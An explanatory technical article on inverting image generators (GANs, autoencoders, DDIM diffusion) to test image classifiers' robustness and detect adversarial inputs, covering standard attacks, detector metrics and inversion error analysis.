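# Inverting Generative Models to Test Image Classifiers and Detect Adversarial Inputs

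## What adversarial inputs are and what inverting a generator means

Generator inversion is a machine learning technique for finding the numbers that would make an image generator produce a given picture. A generator is a model that normally takes a list of random numbers and returns an image resembling its training data. Once researchers have found the numbers for a picture, they can change them a little and run the generator again to get a slightly different picture of the same thing. In image classifier security, these pictures are used to test how consistently a classifier keeps its label as a picture varies, and they can help detect whether someone tampered with an image before the classifier received it.

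### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of brightness values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its neural network scores every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 numbers to one of ten labels.

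An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, while people still see the original class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make a deep network mislabel an image by adding a change that people hardly perceive. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, and found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that the network labels "Panda" and a copy that looks identical but gets a different label.

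The usual definition is short. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, write f for the classifier and x for the clean image; the attacker then looks for an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and it depends on how one measures distance. Under the L∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single value. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which is eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale, or about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and L0 counts the changed pixels. Budgets in different norms are comparable only after a conversion. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74 (with brightness running from 0 to 1).

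The formula uses a small ε in place of human judgement, on the assumption that people give two nearly identical pictures the same label. This works for tiny pixel changes but not for the images that a generator produces, which can differ from the original in thousands of pixels and still show the same panda, or differ by less and show something else.

Why such small changes suffice is still a matter of some dispute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear function, thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way add up to a large one. Their account led to a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method:

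x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)).

Here ℓ is the classifier's error on the image x with true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the error. The attacker moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and takes many smaller steps, bringing the result back within the budget after each one.

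The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance to the original image plus a penalty, with no fixed limit on the distance. The penalty falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class rises relative to the highest other score, until the chosen class leads by a margin κ. With κ at zero, the altered image only just crosses into the wrong class; with a larger κ, the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

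### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the classifier's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker can only send images and read the answers, or cannot even do that, but can still succeed. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier, mount a white-box attack on it and use the altered image against the real target. "Gray-box" covers the cases in between, but definitions vary. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the training data but not the architecture, while Vassilev and colleagues include several other mixtures of knowledge.

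Knowing the classifier is one thing and knowing its defence is another. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separated attackers on the second point. A zero-knowledge attacker has no idea that a detector is in place. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool it together with the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its makers trained it, but does not have the trained detector itself. An attack that somebody designs with knowledge of the defence is an adaptive attack. (NIST's taxonomy counts adaptive attacks as white-box, so the bare phrase "white-box evaluation" leaves open whether the attacker knew about the detector.)

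Whether the attacker knows about the detector greatly affects the results. One of the detectors Carlini and Wagner rebuilt was a second network trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against an attacker who did not know about it. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

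### How a code becomes an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a vector of random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and expands it layer by layer into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images. Its input vector is called the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2018) used codes of 100 numbers for images of handwritten characters. The same code always gives the same image, and arithmetic on codes often changes the image in ways that are meaningful to a viewer, so latent space is useful for editing images.

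An autoencoder also has two networks, but both are trained toward the same goal. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, the decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A plain autoencoder may not produce a sensible image from a random code, so *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses generative autoencoders, whose decoders also learn to turn random codes from a known distribution into plausible images. An autoencoder's practical advantage over a GAN is that its encoder already supplies an approximate code for any image.

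A diffusion model is trained to reverse, step by step, a process that gradually adds noise to a picture until only static remains. To generate a picture, one starts from pure static and has the model denoise it repeatedly. Many samplers add fresh randomness along the way, so the starting noise alone does not determine the result. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) adds none, so the starting noise determines the final picture and serves as its latent code. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes DDIM inversion, a deterministic procedure that maps a clean image to such a code. This code is as large as the image, whereas the codes of GANs and autoencoders are usually far smaller. Latent diffusion models fall in between because they add and remove noise in the compressed space of an autoencoder.

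### Inversion and its namesakes

Inversion, then, means finding a latent code from which the generator reproduces a given image. If G is the generator and x the image, the code is

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²,

or the same expression with another measure of difference in place of squared pixel distance. The image G(z*) is the reconstruction. Creswell and Bharath search for z* by gradient descent and leave the generator as it is; other methods train an encoder to guess the code directly. More than one code may produce the same image. There may also be no code that produces it well. In one of their experiments a GAN that had learned from some 50,000 pictures of shoes returned red shoes without their laces, which suggests that the generator had never learned to represent laces. The classifier has no part in any of this.

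Two other procedures go by nearly the same name, and both run a classifier backwards.

| Procedure | What one has | What one looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Generator inversion | an image and a generator | the latent code of that image |
| Model inversion, a privacy attack | a trained classifier | images typical of the data it learned from |
| Feature inversion | a classifier's internal values for one image | the image that gave those values |

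Model inversion threatens the people whose data trained the classifier. It reconstructs typical members of a class, although Vassilev and colleagues note that it cannot directly recover the training images. Other reconstruction attacks come closer to doing so.

Researchers use feature inversion to study what a classifier retains about its input. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed photographs from only a classifier's final class scores. The reconstructions largely recovered colours, textures and backgrounds, but not left-right orientation. This method is easy to confuse with generator inversion because it used a GAN to produce the images. However, the GAN took the classifier's scores as input, so the reconstructions show what the classifier retained, rather than what the generator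 can produce, as in generator inversion.

### Two tasks

To test a classifier's robustness, the tester inverts many clean images, changes the resulting codes, and generates a set of variations of each image. A variation is label-preserving if people would still assign it to the original class, and a change of label on such a variation counts against the classifier. An image's stability rate is the share of its variations that the classifier labels the same as the image itself. The classifier is evaluated by its average stability rate over many images.

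A detector must decide whether an attacker has altered an incoming image, without being given the image's true label. It computes a suspicion score, such as the distance between the image and its reconstruction or the share of variations on which the label changes, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images it flags. *RAID* (2020), which describes another detector, uses the more general names true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together.

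The two rates have to be considered together. Carlini and Wagner found that, on CIFAR-10, the type of detector described above had a 40% false-alarm rate at a 70% detection rate. If 10 images in 10,000 were adversarial, such a detector would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag 3,996 clean images.

Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) prefers AUC to accuracy because accuracy usually assumes a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit a detector's scores. Because AUC averages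 over all thresholds, a detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates that a working system needs.

A classifier with stable decisions is not necessarily easy to guard, and an invented example shows why. The example has two classifiers, four clean images and four adversarial ones, with 20 variations of each image. An image's suspicion score is the number of its variations that the classifier labels differently from the image itself.

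| | Label changes, clean images | Label changes, adversarial images | Mean stability rate, clean images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 97.5% | 0.375 |
| Classifier B | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 15, 16, 17, 18 | 65% | 1 |

Classifier A does very well on the robustness test, but the detector built on it does worse than chance. This could happen if the attacker used a large margin κ, so that the altered images sit deep inside the wrong class and their variations get the same wrong label. Classifier B does poorly on the robustness test, changing its label on a third of harmless variations, yet any threshold between 8 and 15 separates clean images from altered ones without error. The robustness test uses only clean images, so it doesn't measure the gap between clean and altered images that detection depends on.

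A classifier that is stable under a generator's variations is not necessarily robust in the older, pixel-based sense. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared five classifiers in each of three case studies and found that resistance to worst-case changes of the latent code was associated with accuracy on clean images, but not with resistance to small pixel perturbations.

### The manifold hypothesis

Much of the hope for detecting adversarial inputs rests on two hypotheses about where images lie in the space of possible pixel values. Nearly all combinations of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image look like static, and photographs of frogs or trucks take up a tiny part of the space. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a thin region, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The second hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie a small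 step off the manifold, in a direction in which natural images do not vary.

If both claims were true, and a generator could draw everything on the manifold and nothing else, the closest image it could draw to an adversarial input would be a natural picture without the attacker's changes. A difference between the two images, or a change in the classifier's label, would then reveal the attack. Each of these conditions can fail. A generator that can't draw shoelaces leaves a difference even on unaltered images that contain them. Some adversarial examples are on-manifold, meaning the generator itself could have produced them, so inversion would not remove the attacker's changes. Buzhinsky and colleagues treat the off-manifold claim as a hypothesis and list several studies that made adversarial examples with generative models.

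## Inverting an image and checking the inversion

Both the robustness test and the detector start from an image's latent code, so errors in the code carry over into later steps. Researchers usually find the code by searching for it with gradient descent, training an encoder to predict it, or running a diffusion model backwards. The choice depends mainly on the generator and the number of images to invert.

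| Procedure | Work per image | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the code | hundreds of forward and backward passes through the generator, often from several starting points | GANs and decoders with short codes, trained on one kind of image |
| Trained encoder | one pass, after training the encoder once | the same generators, with many images to invert |
| Encoder followed by descent | one pass plus some descent | the same generators, when the encoder's guess is too rough |
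| DDIM inversion | one noise prediction per step, usually for 20 to 100 steps, and as many again to regenerate the image | diffusion models, including those trained on varied photographs |

### Gradient descent on the code

The basic definition of inversion uses only the distance between the image x and the reconstruction G(z). In practice the search often minimises a longer sum:

L(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖² + λ · d(G(z), x) − β · log p(z).

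Here d is a perceptual distance, which compares patterns instead of single pixels, and p(z) is the probability of the code under the distribution used to sample the generator's codes in training. The weights λ and β control how much these two terms count. The search starts from a random code and moves it in small steps against the gradient of L until L stops falling.

The perceptual distance is included because pixel distance favours blur. If the generator cannot place an edge exactly, a blurred edge gives a smaller pixel distance than a sharp one that is a pixel off. A common choice of d passes both images through a network trained on photographs and compares the network's activations. Creswell and Bharath avoided this for their GANs because features learned from natural scenes may be of little use on handwritten characters, and because they wanted the reconstructions to reflect only what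 the GAN had learned. If d instead uses the features of the classifier under test, the search favours reconstructions that this classifier treats like the original, and the classifier will look more stable than it is.

The structural similarity index avoids the problem because it compares local brightness, contrast and structure without using a network. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) combines this index with mean absolute pixel error and a constraint on the distribution of the codes. Its generator is a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models but can produce an image in a single pass. This makes gradient descent practical, since it doesn't require backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps.

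The penalty on unlikely codes keeps the search near codes like those the generator was trained on. If the codes come from a standard normal distribution, −log p(z) is half the sum of the squared entries plus a constant. Creswell and Bharath averaged it over the entries and used β = 0.01. The penalty did not always bring the reconstruction closer to the target, but it helped make the results look like shoes. β has to stay small because the penalty is lowest when every entry is zero, while a random code of 100 standard normal entries nearly always has a length close to 10. A large β therefore pulls the search towards codes that the generator hardly ever received in training. If the codes come from a uniform range, clipping each entry to that range is enough.

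Gradient descent needs no training and works on any generator whose gradients can be computed, but it is slow and can stop at a poor code. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, pointed out that it needs several random starts and a learning rate tuned to each dataset, and gives poor reconstructions on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10. Inverting images in batches saves some time, and the images don't interfere with each other because each image's loss depends only on its own code.

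### A trained encoder

The obvious way to train an encoder E is to minimise ‖x − G(E(x))‖ over the photographs that trained the generator. Lin and colleagues argued against this, because a GAN cannot produce many of its own training photographs and forcing the encoder to match them leads to blur. They drew random codes instead, generated the images, and trained the encoder on those pairs. Their loss was

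‖z − E(G(z))‖ + 100 · max(‖G(z) − G(E(G(z)))‖, η) + an adversarial term.

The encoder is trained to recover the code and reproduce the image, but bringing the image distance below η does not reduce the loss any further. The adversarial term comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish generated images from their reconstructions. Training requires no photographs, which helps when the owner of the data has released only the generator.

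Lin and colleagues also proved that, under smoothness conditions, an encoder that does well on the sampled codes will do well on nearly all other codes from the same distribution. The proof covers only images that the generator made, so it gives no guarantee for the photographs a tester wants to invert.

The encoder's guess can also serve as the starting point for descent, in place of a random code. Lin and colleagues compared the options on the CIFAR-10 test set and ran an already trained classifier on the reconstructions:

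| Method | Mean squared error | Classifier accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Descent alone, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| Encoder, then 200 steps of descent | 0.08 | 59% |

Descent alone produced the images closest to the originals in pixels, but the classifier recognised the fewest of them. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to whether an inverted image keeps its class. Even 59% is low, since CIFAR-10 classifiers commonly get more than 90% of the original photographs right. This GAN was simple, and a stronger generator would presumably do better, but tests using this one would mostly measure the damage done by inversion.

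Creswell and Bharath raised a different objection to encoders. A bad reconstruction may mean that the generator cannot produce the image or that the encoder's estimate of the latent vector was poor, and the reconstruction alone does not show which. Running gradient descent from the encoder's estimate helps to distinguish the two, because a large improvement in the reconstruction means that the estimate was poor.

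### Running a diffusion model backwards

At step t of a diffusion model, the noisy image is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x_0 is the clean image and ε is random noise. The number α_t gives the remaining strength of the image. It is close to 1 at the first steps and close to 0 when almost nothing but static is left. A network takes x_t and the step number and predicts the noise, written ε_θ(x_t, t). Removing that noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

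x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t.

The DDIM sampler, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, then puts the same predicted noise back at a slightly lower level:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

For inversion we have x_{t−1} and want x_t. Rearranging gives

x_t = √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + [√(1 − α_t) − √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · √(1 − α_{t−1})] · ε_θ(x_t, t).

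This is exact, but x_t appears on both sides: the network would need the very image we are trying to compute. DDIM inversion gets round this with an approximation,

ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t),

so that the noise predicted at one step stands in for the noise at the next. (Some versions also give the network the earlier step number.) The justification is that neighbouring noisy images are nearly identical if the steps are small. Song and colleagues showed that a DDIM step is an instance of Euler's method, which follows a curve in short straight pieces, and with enough pieces one can follow the curve in either direction. Duong, Lei and Lau (2026), in *PGID*, use the same inverse step to read watermarks hidden in the starting noise of generated images.

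A single pixel shows where the error comes from. Suppose the pixel has the value 0.5, α falls from 0.99 to 0.96, and the network predicts noise of 0.20. The inversion step gives

x̂_0 = (0.5 − 0.1 × 0.20) / √0.99 ≈ 0.4824,

new value = √0.96 × 0.4824 + 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ 0.5127.

On the way back the network receives the noisier image. If it predicted 0.20 again, the pixel would return to exactly 0.5. Suppose it predicts 0.25:

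x̂_0 = (0.5127 − 0.2 × 0.25) / √0.96 ≈ 0.4722,

returned value = √0.99 × 0.4722 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.4948.

The pixel's value has fallen by about 0.0052. With these two values of α, the error is always about −0.103 times the change in the predicted noise.

To compare this error with a perturbation budget, both must be on the same pixel scale. Diffusion models usually take pixels scaled from −1 to 1, whereas attackers' budgets usually refer to a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.063 on the diffusion model's scale. If the pixel above is on the diffusion model's scale, the error is about a twelfth of the budget. Ignoring the difference in scale would give a sixth.

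That is one step, and the errors add up. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated the CIFAR-10 test set with different numbers of steps and reported the mean squared error per value on the 0-to-1 scale. Taking the square root gives a typical error that one can set beside the budget:

| Steps each way | Mean squared error | Typical error per value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 30/255 |
| 20 | 0.0065 | 21/255 |
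| 50 | 0.0023 | 12/255 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 8/255 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 5/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 3/255 |

With 50 steps, the reconstruction of a clean image is typically further from the original than any adversarial version within a budget of 8/255. This does not make the reconstruction as harmful to the classifier, because an attacker chooses each change to raise the classifier's error and inversion error is not chosen that way. Inversion error still leaves visible traces. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which uses DDIM inversion to edit images so that a classifier's decision changes, takes 20 steps and attributes the smoothed look of the results to this error.

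An attacker can also make the error worse on purpose. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to an image can disrupt its inversion.

### Reducing the inversion error

The simplest remedy is to use more steps, which increases computation proportionally. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) considers which noise levels to visit. It expresses the extra error of a long step as a difference between noise predictions multiplied by a coefficient similar to the −0.103 above, and notes that the choice of steps received little attention in earlier methods.

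Most other methods go back to the exact equation, which has x_t on both sides. Fixed-point iteration puts a guess for x_t into the right side, computes a new value, and repeats with that value. In the pixel example, the first guess was 0.5 and the result was 0.5127. Suppose the network predicts 0.25 at 0.5127, as it did in the return step. A second round then gives 0.5177. If the network predicts 0.25 there too, the value stops changing and the return step gives exactly 0.5. If it predicts 0.26, the error is 0.001, a fifth of the earlier error.

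Each extra round requires another network evaluation per step, and more rounds do not always help. In *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 4,498 photographs with Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which lower is better, fell from 0.225 with one extra round to 0.199 with three, then rose slightly with four. The best number of rounds varied from image to image.

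Chen and colleagues' own method avoids the extra rounds. The original image is available throughout an inversion, and predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image. They therefore write x_t in terms of the original image plus the network's error in predicting it, and assume that this error is the same as at the previous step. This gives a good guess for x_t without running the network, and one evaluation of the network then completes the step. The table compares the method with DDIM inversion and with two earlier fixed-point methods, AIDI and ReNoise. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean less error.

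| Method | Network evaluations | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 50 | 0.314 | 31.2 |
| ReNoise | 150 | 0.241 | 33.1 |
| AIDI | 150 | 0.221 | 33.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 0.205 | 33.5 |

A PSNR of 33.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 5/255 per value, and 31.2 to about 7/255. The improvement is real, but even the best of these reconstructions differs from its original by an amount comparable to the change an attacker is allowed to make. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild AIDI from its description, so the AIDI figures are less certain than the others.

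A faithful reconstruction can still come from the wrong code. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, tested this on images that they had generated themselves, so that they had the true starting noise for comparison. They also generated an image from a point halfway between the true code and the recovered one. If the two codes are close, that image should look almost like the original. The mean squared errors on celebrity faces were as follows:

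| Method | Code | Reconstruction | Halfway image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.45 | 1.5 s |
| AIDI | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 1.30 | 15 s |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.14 | 76 s |

AIDI's reconstructions are almost perfect, but its codes are hardly more accurate than a guess of all zeros, which would have an error of about 1, and its halfway images were often corrupted. On pictures of bedrooms, however, its codes had an error of only 0.15, against 0.60 for DDIM inversion. Inaccurate codes matter a good deal for robustness testing, because the tester changes the code before regenerating the image. If the recovered code merely happens to reproduce one picture, small changes to it may produce unusable images, and checking the reconstruction won't reveal the problem.

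Zeng and colleagues traced much of the inversion error to the first steps, where the image is nearly clean and the DDIM approximation is least accurate. The error there remained significant even with 1,000 steps. They therefore found the first noisy image by gradient descent, with 1,000 updates, and used fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps. Gradient descent worked badly at those later steps, and they could not explain why.

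Other researchers changed the sampler so that each step has an exact inverse. EDICT, for example, keeps two copies of the noisy image and updates each copy with the noise predicted from the other. Each update leaves the copy that supplied the prediction unchanged, so one can compute the same prediction again and subtract it. In *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026) inverted 140 images and regenerated each with a text prompt that was usually unrelated to it. Many of the exact samplers became unstable and produced implausible pictures. Samplers designed to be more stable, at the expense of a small inversion error, matched the new prompts best, with a similarity score of 23.7 against 11.5 to 22.8 for the exact ones.

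The reconstruction error of these nearly exact samplers grew as Barancikova and colleagues increased guidance, a common setting in text-to-image models that exaggerates the prompt's effect on the predicted noise. The exact samplers' error barely changed. Chen and colleagues set guidance to 1, which adds no exaggeration and is a sensible choice for testing classifiers too.

An exact sampler may well be the best option for small changes to the code. But it reconstructs every image almost unchanged, including adversarial ones, so the distance between an image and its reconstruction could not be used to detect them.

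### Checks before any test

The tester should first invert a set of clean images that the generator did not see in training, regenerate them from the unchanged codes, and measure their distance from the originals. Stating this distance on the same scale as the perturbation budget helps, as does looking at the worst cases as well as the average. With a diffusion model, it is also worth inverting some generated images, as Zeng and colleagues did, because the recovered code can be compared with the true one only for generated images.

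The other essential check is the classifier's accuracy on these unchanged reconstructions. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 1,000 clean images correctly, but only 85% of their reconstructions. The tester then changes the codes and finds 82% accuracy on the resulting variations:

| Images | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95% | – |
| Unchanged reconstructions | 85% | 10 points |
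| Variations | 82% | 3 points |

The middle row shows that 10 of the 13 points were lost before any code was changed. Without that row, the whole drop would look like instability under changes to the codes.

The stability rate has the same problem, because it compares each variation's label with that of the original image. Even if every variation got the same label as the unchanged reconstruction, at least 100 of the 1,000 images would still have a stability rate of zero, and the average could not exceed 90%.

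The true number of changed labels may be higher, because accuracy measures only the net change. If 120 images went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy would also fall from 95% to 85%, but 140 labels would have changed. Counting label changes image by image is therefore better.

One correction is to compare the variations with the reconstruction instead of the original, which removes the inversion error from the count but measures stability around a slightly different picture. Another is to leave out every image whose reconstruction gets a new label, but those are probably the images on which the classifier was least certain, so the remaining ones make it look more stable than it is. Reporting the result on unchanged reconstructions next to the main result takes little extra work and avoids having to choose between the two corrections.

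A drop in accuracy on reconstructions can also be the classifier's fault. If people still see a frog in the reconstruction but the classifier no longer labels it as one, the classifier has failed on a label-preserving variation. It failed on the smoothing, though, so the tester should not report this as sensitivity to pose, colour or whatever else the change of code was meant to alter. Someone has to look at a sample of the reconstructions to tell whether the generator or the classifier is at fault.

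Detection may tolerate rougher inversions than robustness testing. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) argue that the reconstruction need not be perfect for detection, as long as it leaves different traces in clean and adversarial images.

### Where inversion fails

Inversion fails most predictably on images unlike the training data. Creswell and Bharath trained GANs on handwritten characters from 30 alphabets and inverted characters from 20 others. One of the GANs could reproduce the new characters only in part, and they concluded that it had overfitted to the training alphabets. This is a problem for robustness testing, where unusual images are often the most interesting. The failure is harder to notice with DDIM inversion, because the procedure returns a code for any grid of pixels, and the reconstruction may look fine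 even when the code no longer resembles random noise. Zeng and colleagues saw the outline of a person's head in some of the recovered codes, even though the model had generated the images itself.

Compressed latent spaces lose fine detail. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, encode an image of 512 × 512 pixels into one forty-eighth as many numbers before any noise is added. *Tuning-Free Inversion-Enhanced Control for Consistent Image Editing* (2023) treats the autoencoder's own reconstruction as the upper limit for any inversion in that space. Encoding an image and decoding it with no diffusion steps in between shows this limit. If the lettering on a road sign is illegible in the result, a better inversion method won't restore it. This matters most for classifiers that depend on small marks, such as those that distinguish bird species. Diffusion models that work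 directly on pixels have no such limit, but they need a lot of computation for large images.

Datasets with many classes are especially hard for GANs. Creswell and Bharath trained each of their GANs on a single kind of image (characters, shoes or faces), and Lin and colleagues reached 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Diffusion models work better on varied images, and Lorenz and colleagues applied DDIM inversion to ImageNet, a photograph dataset usually divided into 1,000 classes.

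Some generators for such data also need a class label as input. In a robustness test, the tester can supply the true label. A detector has only the classifier's predicted label, and if the image is adversarial, that label is wrong and steers the reconstruction towards the wrong class. A generator that takes no label avoids this problem.

With 1,000 classes, the average accuracy on reconstructions can also hide large differences between classes. A fall of 10 points may mean that every class lost 10 points, or that 200 classes lost 50 points each and the rest lost nothing. In the second case, the test is still usable for all but those 200 classes.

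## Producing variations that keep the correct label

A robustness test needs a correct label for every variation, but nobody has labelled the new images, so the tester copies the original's label and assumes that people would still assign it. If a variation of a handwritten 5 has turned into a 6, a classifier that outputs "6" is right, but the tester counts this as an error. Software testers call the lack of a trusted answer the oracle problem. Using only changes too small to risk altering the correct label doesn't solve it, because such changes also reveal little about the classifier.

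### Random steps around the latent code

The simplest method adds random noise to the code z:

z′ = z + δ · ε, where every entry of ε comes from a standard normal distribution.

The generator stays fixed, and so does any class label or text prompt it takes. The step size δ controls how much the image changes, but the tester cannot choose what changes. One step may thicken the stroke of a digit and the next may slant it.

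With d entries in the code, the step has a length of about δ√d. A code of 100 standard normal entries has a length of about 10, so δ = 0.1 gives a step of length 1 and barely affects the length of the code. With δ = 1 the step is as long as the code itself, and the new code has a length of about 14, which the generator hardly ever received in training. The image may then be distorted or show another class. Rescaling avoids the unusual length:

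z′ = √(1 − δ²) · z + δ · ε.

This code follows the same distribution as the codes used in training for any value of δ, so the image will usually look plausible. But at δ = 1 nothing of the original remains, and a generator without a class label may produce an image of any class.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) instead clamped each entry of the code to the range seen in training. They found in preliminary experiments that this was essential for recognisable images. However, clamping limits each entry separately, so it would leave a code with all 100 entries at 1.4 unchanged, despite its length of 14.

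Truncation pulls the code towards the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied it in StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts the random vector into an intermediate code w:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Here w̄ is the average code. ψ = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. The test used 25 digit images close to the classifier's decision boundary for each setting. People accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation and 20 at ψ = 0.6, but the average perceptual distance between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the digits had become more alike. At ψ = 0.5 people accepted 17, but with so few images the drop from 20 may be due to chance. For an inverted photograph, truncation has another drawback because it moves even the unchanged reconstruction away from the original.

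### Steps along one attribute

To change one attribute, such as a smile, the tester moves the code along a fixed direction:

new code = code + γ × direction.

If the direction n has length 1, γ is the distance moved, and its sign determines whether the smile grows or fades. The part of the code perpendicular to n doesn't change.

One common way to learn n starts with several thousand face images generated from random codes. People or a trained classifier mark which faces are smiling, and a linear classifier then learns to predict the mark from the code alone. Its boundary is a flat surface in latent space, and n is the direction perpendicular to it. A rougher method subtracts the average code of the unsmiling faces from the average code of the smiling ones. Without any marks, one can compute the directions in which codes or the outputs of early layers vary most and look at what each direction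 changes, but there may be none for the desired attribute. With any of these methods, it helps to move some new codes along n and check whether the smile changes.

The length of the code is a poor indicator that γ is too large, because a step of 5 at right angles to a code of length 10 increases the length to only 11.2. The position along n is a better indicator. For standard normal codes, it also follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 3 in only about one code in 740. The generator was trained on few codes beyond that point, so the face may become distorted or change in age or identity along with the smile.

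A pair of text prompts can also define a direction. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, used models that represent images and text as vectors in one shared space. They rotate the image's vector from one prompt towards the other and hold fixed the part unrelated to either prompt. In their example, the photograph shows gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and the second prompt describes triangular gyoza. The prediction remains "gyoza" up to 0.77 of the full change and then becomes "samosa". People would need to judge whether the altered dumpling still counts as gyoza, but the method produces no image to show them. The real photographs nearest to the fully changed vector included samosas, which suggests that the correct label may have changed too.

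### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model can produce variations without inversion. The tester adds noise to the original image up to a chosen step τ, and the model denoises it from there. Fresh noise gives a different variation each time. The step τ controls how much the image changes, and features still discernible under the noise stay roughly the same.

Large shapes survive noise better than small details. Suppose a patch differs from its surroundings by 0.2 in brightness, and α_τ, the remaining strength of the image at step τ, is 0.5. The difference shrinks to 0.14, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging over the patch reduces the noise to 0.35 for a patch of 4 pixels and 0.035 for one of 400. The difference is then four times the noise level for the large patch but less than half the noise level for the small one, so the model has to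 guess what the small patch looked like.

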